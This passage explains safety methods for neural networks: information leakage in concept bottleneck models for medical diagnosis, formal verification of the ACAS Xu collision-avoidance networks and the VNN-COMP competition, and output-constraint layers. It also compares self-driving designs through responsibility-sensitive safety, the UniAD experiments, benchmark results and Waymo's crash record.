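A concept score can carry information beyond the concept it is named for, as Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues showed with handwritten digits in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021). Their model had to say whether a digit was odd or even using two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", but the data contained no 4s or 5s. Both true concepts were therefore always "no", and a predictor given only those could do no better than guess, with 50% accuracy. A sequential model reached 69%, because its score for "is a 4" reflects how much a digit resembles a 4, and that resemblance helps to separate the other odd digits from the even ones. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines leakage as accuracy beyond the best that the true concepts allow, which here is 19 percentage points.

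Their other experiment left out a concept that the task needed. The answer was "yes" if at least two of three unrelated conditions held, and the model had concepts for only two of them. The researchers measured the AUC, the chance that a random "yes" case scores higher than a random "no" case, with ties counting half. When exactly one of the two known conditions holds, the answer depends on the missing one. This happens in half of the "yes" cases and half of the "no" cases, so a quarter of the yes-no pairs are ties, and the best possible AUC is 1 − ½ × ¼ = 0.875. The joint model's AUC was 0.999, so its two concept scores must also have carried information about the third condition.

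### Why leakage spoils corrections

When a user sets "fur" to exactly 1, the small difference that identified the cat disappears, so a correct edit can produce a wrong answer. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) give a medical example in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*. A model recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. Treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which those concepts don't cover, so the model may learn to encode signs of spread in the tumour-grade score. When a doctor corrects the grade, the recommendation then changes for reasons unrelated to the grade.

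High concept accuracy doesn't rule this out. Parisini and colleagues compared two models that identified both the concepts and the answers almost perfectly on artificial pictures of shapes. When the researchers supplied the true concepts, one model's accuracy held and the other's fell by 67 percentage points.

They also proposed a direct measure of how much a concept's score reveals about the diagnosis beyond what the true concept does:

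leakage of concept i = max(0, [I(score_i, y) − I(c_i, y)] / H(y))

H(y) is the uncertainty about the diagnosis, and I is how much of it the score or the true concept removes. If a true finding removes 20% of the uncertainty and its score removes 35%, the leakage is 0.15. However, a model can also have low leakage because it doesn't use the concepts at all. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), one design had a leakage of only 0.0017, against 0.0523 for a standard bottleneck model, because it predicted the answer from the image rather than from its concepts.

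### Yes-or-no concepts

The simplest remedy is to round every concept score to yes or no before passing it to f. In *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022), rounding brought accuracy back to about 50% on tasks where the concepts contained no information about the answer. It usually also reduces accuracy somewhat on real tasks.

Havasi and colleagues recovered most of that loss by having the network predict concepts one at a time, each from the image and the concepts before it. Such a network can learn that fur and scales never occur together, while one that predicts each concept separately cannot. On the bird photographs they found:

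| Model | All concepts right | Species right |
|---|---|---|
| Joint, unrounded scores (λ = 0.01) | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Joint, unrounded scores (λ = 0.1) | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| Rounded | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Rounded, predicted one at a time | 81.4% | 81.7% |

The first row shows leakage most clearly, because the model almost never got the full set of concepts right but usually named the species correctly. The last row probably overstates the benefit of the remedy. All birds of a species have the same concept labels in this dataset, so a network that recognises the species can fill in the remaining concepts. The gains were smaller on hospital records, where the task was to predict a warning score from patients' vital signs. Predicting concepts one at a time also made each pass through those records take about seven times as long.

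Rounding does not fully solve the problem either. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can together carry more information about the image than expected.

### When the list of concepts is incomplete

A model with rounded concepts can only be as accurate as its list of concepts allows. Parisini and colleagues measured this on a set of skin lesions with 18 named concepts. A classifier given the true values of all 18 could separate benign from malignant lesions with 99.9% accuracy, which fell to 84.0% after they removed a large share of the concepts. Models with unrounded scores made up for missing concepts by leaking, and 14 of the 15 kinds of model they compared across datasets leaked more with an incomplete list. They advise developers to train a classifier on the true concepts first. If no classifier is accurate enough and more concepts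 aren't available, the task does not suit this approach.

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, considers that advice impractical because real concept lists are nearly always incomplete. The alternative is to permit leakage and control it. With 22 bird concepts, an independent model identified 47.6% of the birds. A model with 500 extra unnamed numbers alongside the concepts identified 73.3%, and its concept predictions were about as good. To keep corrections effective, training added a further penalty:

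L_int = average of L_Y(f(c, z), y)

Here c stands for the true concepts and z for the extra numbers, so f is trained on fully corrected cases. The resulting model also used the concepts much as the independent model did. For each species, its five most important inputs included on average 4.3 of the independent model's top five, compared with 4.5 shared between two training runs of the independent model.

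This is good evidence that leakage doesn't have to ruin corrections. But a gain of nearly 26 percentage points came from unnamed numbers, which a radiologist could not check. The same worry applies to concept embedding models, a popular design that represents each concept by a list of numbers instead of a single number. Parisini and colleagues point out that removing up to 90% of the bird concepts leaves these models' accuracy almost unchanged, so the models can't depend much on the named concepts.

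Training only on fully corrected cases also causes a problem, because a busy doctor will correct one or two concepts and leave the rest. In the knee example, suppose the true scores are 1 for narrowing and 3 for spurs, which gives grade 2. The model scores both as 2 and also gets grade 2, because its errors cancel. Even without any leakage, if the radiologist corrects only the narrowing score, the grade falls to 1.5, which is less accurate.

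In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) called a set of corrections harmful if it raises the average error. They proved that the harm can be arbitrarily large even when a model almost exactly meets Espinosa Zarlenga's conditions for harmless leakage. In their experiments, L_int reduced the harm from correcting every concept but did not reliably prevent harm from correcting only a few. They added a second penalty that applies whenever correcting one more concept increases the error. Using both penalties made harm from partial corrections much rarer and smaller, with little effect on accuracy.

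### Who labels the concepts

Every training image needs a label for every concept, and in medicine the labeller has to be an expert. The bird dataset avoids much of this work by giving all birds of a species the same labels, even when a photograph taken from behind hides the striped breast. That shortcut does not work for patients, because two people with the same grade of arthritis can have different findings.

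Using what doctors already know about which findings accompany which diagnoses can reduce the number of images that need concept labels. *Less Annotation, More Interpretation* (2026) does this for mammograms and lung nodules. With concept labels on at most 20% of the images, its models predicted concepts better than standard bottleneck models did, and their diagnoses were nearly as accurate as those of unrestricted networks.

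Other methods need no concept labels. A language model suggests concepts for the task, and CLIP, a network trained to match images with text, scores how well each one fits the image. Liu, Lin and Tang (2026) warn in *Local–Global Aware Concept Bottleneck Models for Interpretable Image Classification* that these scores are unreliable in medical imaging, because CLIP responds to the image as a whole and the evidence is often in one small region. *Less Annotation, More Interpretation* likewise found that general vision-language models could not reliably identify fine details of tumours without further training. Espinosa Zarlenga notes that models using automatic concepts still tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks, and Parisini and colleagues expect them to leak as sequential models do.

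### Whether concepts help the people who use them

The case for concept bottlenecks in medicine rests on a doctor and a model doing better together. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, tested this with 705 members of the public. One group judged whether emails were fraudulent, and another told two species of sparrow apart. The model was right on 80% of the items, and participants had different amounts of help from it:

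| Help from the model | Emails judged correctly | Sparrows judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Its answer | 81% | 79% |
| Its answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Its answer and concepts they could change | 83% | 83% |

The differences between the three kinds of help were not statistically significant. About a third of the people who could change the concepts never did. Among those who did, accuracy on the sparrows was 86%, significantly better than with the answer alone. These participants may have been more motivated, although excluding inactive participants made no such difference for the emails. The email concepts, such as "time pressure", are also more open to interpretation than a striped chest. Even on the sparrows, participants changed only 33% of the wrong concepts, so partial correction is likely to be normal.

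There is less evidence from clinicians. Bogani and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Furby and colleagues in which people with dermatology expertise could correct a model's concepts. The study had no comparison group that worked unaided or received only the model's answer, so any benefit could have come from the answer alone. In *Vision-Language Models Encode Clinical Guidelines for Concept-Based Medical Reasoning* (2026), one breast radiologist assessed whether a model had interpreted and combined its concepts sensibly in 20 cases. Such a review can reveal clinically absurd reasoning, but it is far too small to measure whether doctors diagnose more accurately with the model's help.

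## Aircraft collision avoidance: proving what a network outputs for given inputs

Neural network verification constrains only what a network outputs for given inputs, whereas a concept bottleneck restricts what can pass through the network's middle layers. An engineer writes a specification, here a region of inputs and a condition on the output, and tries to prove that the network meets the condition for every input in the region. The standard test case is ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid other aircraft.

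### Forty-five small networks

Engineers first built ACAS Xu as a table that gives the best advice for each combination of sensor measurements. The table takes up more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for certified aircraft hardware. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) studies a prototype that replaces the table with 45 neural networks totalling less than 3 megabytes. Earlier certification work relied partly on 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a network can still give bad advice for inputs those simulations did not cover.

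Each network receives five numbers: the distance ρ to the other aircraft (the intruder), the angle θ at which it appears, its heading ψ relative to the aircraft's own, and the two speeds, v_own and v_int. The previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation determine which of the 45 networks to use. The network scores five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong one is 3. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

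One property that Katz and colleagues checked is that if an intruder is straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft, the network does not advise "clear of conflict". In feet, radians and feet per second, the input region is

1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800
−0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06
ψ ≥ 3.10
v_own ≥ 980
v_int ≥ 960

and the condition on the output is

score(clear of conflict) > the lowest of the other four scores

A heading difference of π, about 3.14, means the two aircraft are flying in opposite directions. The property places no condition on the network's 300 hidden neurons.

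### A proof by hand

Each hidden neuron in these networks computes a weighted sum and replaces a negative result with zero, an operation known as ReLU. Take a network with one input x, three such neurons and an output y:

a = max(0, x)
b = max(0, −x)
c = max(0, x + 2)
y = a + b + c

Suppose we want to prove that y is at most 4.5 whenever x is between −1 and 1. The simplest method is to bound each layer in turn. Both a and b lie between 0 and 1, and c lies between 1 and 3, so y is at most 1 + 1 + 3 = 5, which is too loose a bound to prove that y is at most 4.5.

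The next step is to split the problem by whether x is positive or negative:

- If x ≥ 0, then a = x, b = 0 and c = x + 2, so y = 2x + 2, which is at most 4.
- If x ≤ 0, then a = 0, b = −x and c = x + 2, so y = 2.

In both cases y is at most 4, which proves the property. If the limit had been 3.5, the first case would have produced a counterexample, x = 1, where y = 4.

Three neurons that can each be on or off have eight combinations, but one split was enough here because it settled a and b together, and c is always on in this region. Without such shortcuts, a network with 300 neurons could require checking 2^300 cases. Katz and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every instance quickly.

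The first bound was too loose because it allowed a and b to equal 1 at the same time, which no value of x can produce. Newer tools avoid much of this looseness by bounding neurons with straight lines instead of fixed numbers. When x is between −1 and 1, a is at most (x + 1)/2 and b is at most (1 − x)/2. These two bounds add up to 1, so y is at most 1 + x + 2 = x + 3, which is never more than 4. This proves the property without any split.

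### What Reluplex found

Reluplex, the method that Katz and colleagues introduced, searches for an input that violates the property. It starts with values that may break the ReLU rule at some neurons and repairs them one at a time. It splits into cases only after it has repaired the same neuron five times. After splits on about a tenth of the neurons, tighter bounds often settled all the others. These are some of the results:

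| Situation and required advice | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant, much slower intruder: "clear of conflict" scores below a fixed limit | 45 | Held for 41, no answer for 4 | 4.6 days |
| Intruder ahead, flying towards the aircraft: not "clear of conflict" | 42 | Held for all | 7.8 hours |
| Intruder near, approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Held | 5.4 hours |
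| Large vertical separation: no strong turn | 1 | No answer | – |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Violated | 11.1 hours |

The violation was a real error, because the network's advice differed from the original table's. Simulations had already shown signs of the discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

Another property failed for 35 of 36 networks because it was too strict. It required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring advice when the intruder is distant and slow. But the networks are strongly biased toward repeating their previous advice, so after advising a turn they may rank "clear of conflict" last even in this situation. The researchers later judged this acceptable.

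Reluplex also used ordinary computer arithmetic, which rounds numbers. It kept the accumulated rounding error small, but Katz and colleagues acknowledged that this did not guarantee correct answers, so its results were less certain than a proof checked in Lean.

### What the tools can handle now

Researchers have compared verification tools in an annual competition since 2020. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and a tool solves it by proving the property or finding a violation. The 2025 edition had eight teams and 25 sets of problems (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 report gives results for 13 tools on 30 sets (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

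The ACAS Xu problems are now easy. Three tools settled all 186 combinations of network and property within the limit of about two minutes each, and many took only a few seconds. The properties held in 139 cases and failed in 47. The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, combines straight-line bounds with case splitting and runs on graphics processors. Its results on other networks varied widely:

| Network | Parameters | Property | Settled by the winner |
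|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Advice across a range of encounters | 186 of 186 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | Same label after small changes to between one pixel and all of them | 18 of 18 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Same label after changes of up to 1/255 in every pixel value | 123 of 200 |
| Traffic sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | Same label after small changes to the image | 36 of 45, all violations |

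The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG16 is more than a thousand times as large as the transformers, but transformers contain several kinds of nonlinear operations that are harder to bound than ReLU. The choice of problems also matters, since the organisers of the transformer set had removed images that a simple method could verify. No tool proved any property of the traffic sign classifiers.

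None of this comes close to verifying a large language model. The sentence-classification problems, for instance, concern a network with about 4,000 parameters that processes a language model's output.

A tool can also be wrong, and the error is harder to catch when it reports that a property holds, because it usually supplies nothing others can check. A tool that reports a violation has to supply the input, and anyone can run the network on it. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, but that set contains few violations that could expose a false proof, and ACT received penalties for wrong or unsupported answers on two other sets. The fourth-placed tool, NeuralSAT, received 94 such penalties and the winner received one. The runner-up, Vibecheck, received none, although its developers had built it in two months using an AI coding agent. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually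 to require tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

### Building the constraint into the output layer

Verification happens after training, so if it finds a violation, somebody has to retrain the network and verify it again. The alternative is to give the network a final layer that cannot produce a forbidden output.

Brosowsky, Dünkel and colleagues (2020), in *Sample-Specific Output Constraints for Neural Networks*, propose such a design, ConstraintNet, and describe how it could control a car that is following another. A separate program uses the sensor readings to calculate the lowest and highest safe acceleration, a_min and a_max. The network produces two numbers, and a standard function called softmax turns them into positive weights w_1 and w_2 that add up to 1. The car's acceleration is then

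w_1 × a_min + w_2 × a_max

If the safe range is −3 to 1 metres per second squared and the weights are 0.25 and 0.75, the acceleration is 0. A weighted average of two numbers always lies between them, so the output is in the safe range even if the network is untrained. The same method works for any convex shape (one without dents or holes) that has corners, by taking a weighted average of its corners. The weights are never exactly 0 or 1, so the output can get arbitrarily close to a corner but never reach it.

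Brosowsky and colleagues reported no experiments, so it is unknown how well such a controller would drive. The guarantee also depends on the separate program, which assumes that the car ahead will keep its current acceleration. If that car suddenly brakes hard, an acceleration within the calculated range may be unsafe.

Min and Azizan (2024), in *HardNet*, let the network produce any output and then correct it. Suppose the rule is that the first output must be at least as large as the second, and the network produces (3, 5). The rule is broken by 2, so the final layer adds 1 to the first output and subtracts 1 from the second, which gives (4, 4). An output of (6, 5) would stay as it is. For several rules at once, the corrected output is

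f + A⁺ [ max(0, b_low − A f) − max(0, A f − b_high) ]

Here f is the network's output, and the rules require each entry of A f to lie between the matching entries of b_low and b_high. A, b_low and b_high can all change with the input x. The pseudoinverse of A, written A⁺, converts the corrections needed for the rules into changes to the outputs. Min and Azizan proved that the corrected output always satisfies every rule if the rules are compatible and no row of A is a linear combination of the others. The condition on the rows means that A can't have more rows than the network has outputs.

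Min and Azizan proved that their constraint leaves a network useful, rather than forcing it, for example, always to give the same safe answer. If the unconstrained network can approximate every function in some broad class, the corrected one can approximate every function in that class that obeys the rules, because an output close to a permitted target needs only a small correction. The theorem requires a bounded range of inputs and rules whose matrix A varies continuously with the input. It guarantees that a suitable network exists, but not that training will find it.

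In one experiment, Min and Azizan trained networks on 50 points between −1.2 and 1.2 and tested them between −2 and 2. HardNet had an average squared error of 0.16, and none of its outputs broke the rules. An ordinary network had an error of 1.85. A third network was trained with a soft constraint, a penalty for breaking the rules that applied only at the training points. Its error was 2.36, and its average violation was slightly larger than the ordinary network's.

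HardNet's formula cannot directly enforce the ACAS Xu property about an approaching intruder. That property requires at least one of four advisories to score lower than "clear of conflict", but the formula can only enforce rules that must all hold at once. A designer could require "strong left" to score no higher than "clear of conflict", but this would make part of the decision in advance. Verification can handle the original property because it only has to check the network's outputs.

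### Inputs that nobody can describe

"Straight ahead" is easy to write as a range of θ because ACAS Xu's sensors have already turned their signals into an angle. The proofs assume that this angle is correct. A camera provides only pixel values, and nobody can write inequalities over pixels that pick out exactly the images with a pedestrian ahead, because those inequalities would be a perfect pedestrian detector.

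Most image properties in the competition therefore start from one photograph and allow small changes to its pixels. One set of problems allows an indoor robot's camera to move by as little as a hundredth of a millimetre. The winner settled 99 of those 100 problems, but such proofs do not cover a photograph of the same room taken one step to the left.

A more ambitious approach puts an image-generating network in front of the network being checked. In one set of problems, the generator receives a distance and four numbers that control the surroundings, and draws a road scene with a vehicle at that distance. The network being checked estimates the distance from the picture, and its estimate must stay close to the distance given to the generator. An engineer can write this property as inequalities on five numbers. Of the 21 problems, the winner proved 8 and found violations in 12. Another set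 applies the same idea to an aircraft that steers along a taxiway by camera.

These proofs cover whole ranges of scenes, but only scenes that the generator can produce. If it cannot produce a vehicle on its side, the proofs do not cover that case. Engineers can test whether the generated images represent what a real camera will record, but they cannot prove it in this way.

### From one decision to a whole flight

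A proof about one piece of advice does not prove that the aircraft will avoid a collision. In the property about the approaching intruder, the two aircraft close at 1,940 feet per second or more, so even from 1,800 feet apart they would meet in less than a second. A strong turn of 3 degrees per second would move the aircraft only about 22 feet sideways in that time. The network can therefore satisfy the property even if it advises the turn far too late. Even with more time, it could alternate between "strong left" and "strong right", satisfying the property at every moment while the aircraft flies almost straight. Katz and colleagues left open whether following the networks' advice actually prevents collisions.

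To prove safety over time, engineers need a description of how each action changes the situation. They can then use the same kind of argument as in sorting by swaps, with "the system is in a safe state" as the property P. The condition on each output is an endpoint constraint for the network but a step constraint for the whole flight.

Min and Azizan apply this to a simulated vehicle that has to avoid two obstacles. They use a control barrier function h, which is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. The final layer allows only commands for which

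rate of change of h ≥ −α h

where α is a positive constant. Suppose h is the distance to the edge in metres and α is 1 per second. At 10 metres the vehicle can approach the edge at up to 10 metres per second, at 1 metre it can approach at only 1 metre per second, and at the edge it can't go any further. If it starts in the safe region, it stays there.

HardNet's vehicle never broke the safety rule. Its average score, which combines how far it strayed from its target with how much control effort it used, was 519 (lower is better). A conventional method that makes the smallest safe change to an existing controller's commands was also safe but averaged 948. A network trained with penalties averaged 480 but broke the rule.

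The competition also includes problems about whole control loops. One set combines a controller, the equations of motion and the safety limits in a single network. The property to prove is that, across the entire range of states, every state marked as safe obeys the limits and leads only to other states marked as safe. Three tools settled all 12 problems, proving the property in six and finding violations in the other six. These systems are small, with two to six numbers describing the state.

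Another set of problems concerns a drone that has to settle at a target. The set's designers trained a second network to compute a quantity that should fall as the drone moves, much as the number of inversions falls with every swap in the sorting method. Two tools settled all 80 problems, and no other tool proved any of the 68 properties that hold. To make the calculation manageable, the designers replaced the drone's equations of motion with a small network that approximates them. The proofs therefore apply to the approximation, and a real drone could behave differently if the approximation is poor or a gust pushes the drone off course.

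## Self-driving cars: separate modules or one network with outer checks

The ACAS Xu networks receive the other aircraft's position as a distance and an angle. A self-driving car has to work out what is around it from cameras, and often radar and laser sensors, before it can choose a path. Engineers usually divide this work into perception (finding the road, vehicles and people), prediction (estimating where they will move) and planning (choosing the car's path).

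In a modular design, each stage of driving is handled by a separate program with a defined output that engineers can test. Perception, for example, passes on a list of objects with their positions and speeds. In an end-to-end design, engineers train one network to go from sensor data to driving, mostly by imitating human drivers, and they set requirements only for the driving rather than for every stage. Many recent systems fall between the two. Engineers train the network as a whole, but also train parts of it to produce labelled intermediate outputs or have a separate program check the planned path.

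In their survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) warn that "end-to-end" now covers everything from direct steering to networks with many supervised intermediate outputs. They think it is more useful to ask which intermediate outputs must stay available for safety checks and debugging.

### A pedestrian behind a van

Suppose a car is driving down a residential street at 10 metres per second (36 km/h) and fails to brake hard when a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van, 12 metres ahead.

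With separate modules, engineers can check the object list first. If the pedestrian isn't on it, perception failed, and they can look for similar failures by running the perception program on labelled recordings. If the pedestrian is on the list but the predicted path has them waiting beside the van, the fault is in prediction. If both outputs are right, the planner braked too late.

However, the list leaves things out. The camera may have shown a foot under the van a second earlier, but a planner that receives only a list of pedestrians and vehicles can't react to it. Guan and colleagues add that engineers often tune perception to detect as many objects as possible, a goal only weakly related to driving well.

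A single network trained only on driving could learn to slow down for the foot. But when it fails, engineers see only a bad path and can't tell whether the network failed to detect the pedestrian or predicted that they would stop. Having the network output a path rather than pedal and steering commands helps, because a program can check the path for collisions before the car follows it.

If the network also produces an object list, engineers can check whether the pedestrian is on it. But the planner may also use other information from inside the network, much as a concept bottleneck can leak, so the list is useful but incomplete evidence about the failure.

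An independent check on the path could stop the car whatever the cause of the error, as long as the check has the pedestrian's position. If it uses the same object list as the planner, it will miss any pedestrian missing from that list, so it needs its own way of detecting people, ideally with different sensors.

### Responsibility-sensitive safety

The best-known rule for such a check is responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS), from the driving-systems company Mobileye. RSS, described in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), turns the legal duty to take reasonable care into limits on how a car may accelerate, brake and steer. It works with any design because it applies to the car's outputs.

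For a car following another in the same lane, the smallest safe gap is

d = max(0, v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + a ρ)² / (2b) − v_f² / (2B))

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The formula assumes the worst case, in which the front car brakes as hard as it can, at B, while the rear car accelerates at a until it responds and then brakes at only b. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it responds. The third is the rear car's braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance.

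Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second, with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2, b = 5 and B = 8 metres per second squared. The safe gap is

10 + 0.25 + 44.1 − 25 = 29.35 metres

*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) explains that the rear car may accelerate or brake freely within its limits while the gap is larger than this. Once the gap becomes too small, the car has half a second to respond and must then brake at 5 or more until the gap is safe again.

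Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car following this rule never hits the car in front, as long as the front car doesn't reverse or brake harder than B. The rear car starts at a safe distance. The gap must become unsafe before any collision, and at that moment there is still just enough room for the required braking. The rear car therefore either returns to a safe gap or stops in time, and the same argument applies the next time the gap becomes unsafe. As with the sorting method, a condition on each step is enough to guarantee a property of the whole journey.

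When several cars are nearby, a program calculates the self-driving car's highest permitted acceleration with respect to each one and applies the lowest of these limits. This works because the rule only requires the car to accelerate less or brake more. If the rule also required the car to speed up when another approached quickly from behind, the car could have to accelerate and brake at the same time.

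An output layer that restricts its values to a calculated range can enforce a rule like this. The earlier ConstraintNet example assumed that the car ahead would keep its current acceleration. *Constrained Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Environments* (Brosowsky, 2023) replaced that assumption with limits derived from RSS and used them to train a car-following controller in simulation. The limits formally rule out rear-end collisions under the model's assumptions.

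### What the rule assumes

The guarantee holds only if the numbers in the formula are right. If the front car can brake at 10 instead of 8, it stops 5 metres sooner, and a car following at 29.35 metres may hit it. A designer could guard against any braking by treating the front car as already stopped, but the gap would then have to be 54.35 metres, which is too long for ordinary traffic. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to help set these values, because they determine how much risk a car may take.

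Road conditions matter even more. If ice reduces the rear car's braking to 2 m/s² while the front car is on dry road, the safe gap grows to 95.5 metres. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) points out that using a single worst-case gap for all conditions would produce a car few people want to use. The car could instead adjust the gap to the conditions, but it would then have to measure them correctly.

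The pedestrian behind the van is a harder case. With the same values, a car travelling at 10 metres per second may need 17.35 metres to stop, so it can't be sure of stopping within 12. At 7 metres per second it would need 10.15 metres. RSS requires a car to allow for people it can't see, but lets it assume that they will behave reasonably, so it doesn't have to crawl past every van in case somebody runs out. If somebody does run out, the car must brake at once, but under the model it isn't responsible if they collide.

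A car can therefore follow every rule and still hit someone. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept this, because a car surrounded by others on a motorway can't guarantee that none of them will swerve into it. They prove instead that no collisions would happen if everyone on the road followed the rules.

### UniAD and the value of intermediate outputs

*Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) reports the clearest test of intermediate outputs. Its network, UniAD, tracks road users, maps the road, forecasts how each road user will move, and predicts which parts of the ground will be occupied. It then plans a path for the next three seconds. The researchers trained versions with different combinations of these tasks on nuScenes, a collection of 1,000 recorded scenes, mainly from Boston and Singapore.

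They reported two measures. Path error is the average distance between the planned path and the path the human driver took. Collision rate is how often a car following the planned path would have overlapped another road user in the recording.

| Training | Path error | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| Planning only | 1.13 m | 0.77% |
| All tasks, with separate outputs | 1.15 m | 0.94% |
| All tasks except occupancy, feeding into planning | 1.01 m | 0.72% |
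| All tasks, feeding into planning | 1.00 m | 0.43% |

The intermediate tasks helped only when their results fed into planning. A network trained on all of them with separate outputs did slightly worse than one trained on planning alone. The full version has more parts than the planning-only one, so some of the gain may come from its size, but comparing versions of one system still gives much better evidence than comparing unrelated systems.

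UniAD also adjusts its path before the car would follow it. It looks for the path with the lowest value of

λ_1 × (distance from the original path) + λ_2 × (closeness to occupied ground)

where λ_1 and λ_2 set how much each part counts. This reduced collisions within the first second from 0.30% to 0.13%, and moved the path about 10 centimetres further from the human driver's. The adjustment is a soft constraint, because a large enough detour can outweigh a small risk of collision. It isn't an independent check either, since it relies on UniAD's own forecast of which ground will be occupied.

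Hu and colleagues also describe cases in which UniAD failed to detect an object but still planned a reasonable path. These cases confirm that the object list doesn't contain everything the planner uses.

### Recorded drives and simulated ones

Testing a planner on recorded drives takes few resources, but nothing in the recording reacts to the planned path. If the human driver steered around a pedestrian, a planner that stops safely instead gets a large path error. The test also restarts each plan from the human driver's position, so the planner never has to recover from its own mistakes. In simulation, the car goes where the planner sends it, so small errors can build up.

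*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares published results from both kinds of test. The simulated one, Bench2Drive, has 220 short routes. A car's driving score on each route is the percentage it completes, reduced for every violation. Hitting a pedestrian multiplies the score by 0.5 and running a red light by 0.7, so a car that finishes a route but does both scores 35.

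Across seven models, the researchers found no significant correlation between path error and driving score. UniAD had the smallest path error but the second-lowest score. They also cite an earlier study in which a small network matched the best path errors on nuScenes using only the car's own speed and acceleration. That network received no images, so it couldn't have braked for a pedestrian.

Path error has since become an even less useful way to rank models. *FactorDrive* (2026) reports an average error of 0.30 metres, one centimetre below the previous record.

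A better test on recorded drives, NAVSIM, scores collisions, staying on the road and progress instead of similarity to the human driver. Across eight models, its ranking largely agreed with the one from simulation:

| Model | NAVSIM score | Driving score in simulation | Routes without a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 83.4 | 45.8 | 16% |
| VADv2 | 89.3 | 76.2 | 50% |
| SafeDrive | 91.6 | 66.8 | 42% |
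| SparseDriveV2 | 92.0 | 89.2 | 70% |
| DriveSuprim | 93.5 | 83.0 | 60% |

A model's progress in the recorded scenes predicted its simulation score much better than its collision avoidance did, partly because all eight models avoided nearly all collisions in those scenes. SafeDrive had the best collision score but came fifth in simulation, where slow driving loses points, so a higher driving score doesn't always mean a safer car.

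The newer models are clearly better than UniAD, but they differ from it in too many ways to attribute the improvement to any one design choice. No result here repeats UniAD's controlled comparison in simulation. Guan and colleagues cite tests in which strong models did much worse after small changes to familiar scenes. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues warn that even a good simulator may leave out how people react to a new planner's odd behaviour. Success in simulation is therefore still weaker evidence than success on the road.

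### What is known about the companies' designs

These research results are hard to match to the cars that companies operate. In 2023, Hu and colleagues wrote that most companies used a separate model for each task, and that Mobileye, Tesla and Nvidia used one network with shared layers and a separate output for each task. Tesla and Wayve, a British company, have since called their systems end-to-end, but the term covers so many designs that it is not very informative. An outsider would need to know which intermediate outputs the companies supervise, what information reaches the planner, and whether a separate program can overrule the planner.

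Waymo, which runs the largest driverless taxi service in the United States, has published a research model called EMMA that takes camera images and written prompts and outputs planned paths, objects and road layouts as text. In their survey, Guan and colleagues list only offline tests and no public code for EMMA. Because it is a research model, we can't infer from it what software the taxis run. The survey leaves out purely proprietary systems when companies published too little detail to compare them.

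### Waymo's safety record

Waymo has far more evidence about results. It reports that its cars drove over 270 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco. It counts 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance (82% fewer), and 55 fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths (95% fewer). These figures imply roughly 185 injury crashes instead of about 1,025, and about three serious ones instead of 58. They include crashes that were other people's fault.

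Quartz (2026) reports 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians over the 220 million miles to March. The research behind these figures has passed peer review, and Waymo must report its crashes to federal authorities. This is strong evidence that the cars injure fewer people than human drivers do on the roads where they operate. But those are city roads that Waymo has mapped in advance, and an earlier version of Waymo's data page used human crash rates for surface streets, not freeways.

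The record can't show which design is safer, because it compares Waymo with human drivers rather than with another design. Even a direct comparison with a rival's fleet would be hard to interpret, because the two fleets would probably differ in their sensors, maps and roads, and perhaps in whether a person sat behind the wheel ready to take over. To isolate the effect of the design, a company would have to run two versions of its software in the same cars on the same routes.

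Deaths are also too rare to settle the question quickly. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues estimate that human drivers have one fatal accident per million hours of driving, which is about 30 million miles at 30 miles per hour. A fleet with the same rate would have a 37% chance of driving 30 million miles without a fatal accident. Showing that a fleet is a thousand times safer than human drivers would take about 30 billion miles, more than a hundred times Waymo's total. They add that any change to the planning software would, strictly speaking, mean driving those miles again.

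### The freeway suspension

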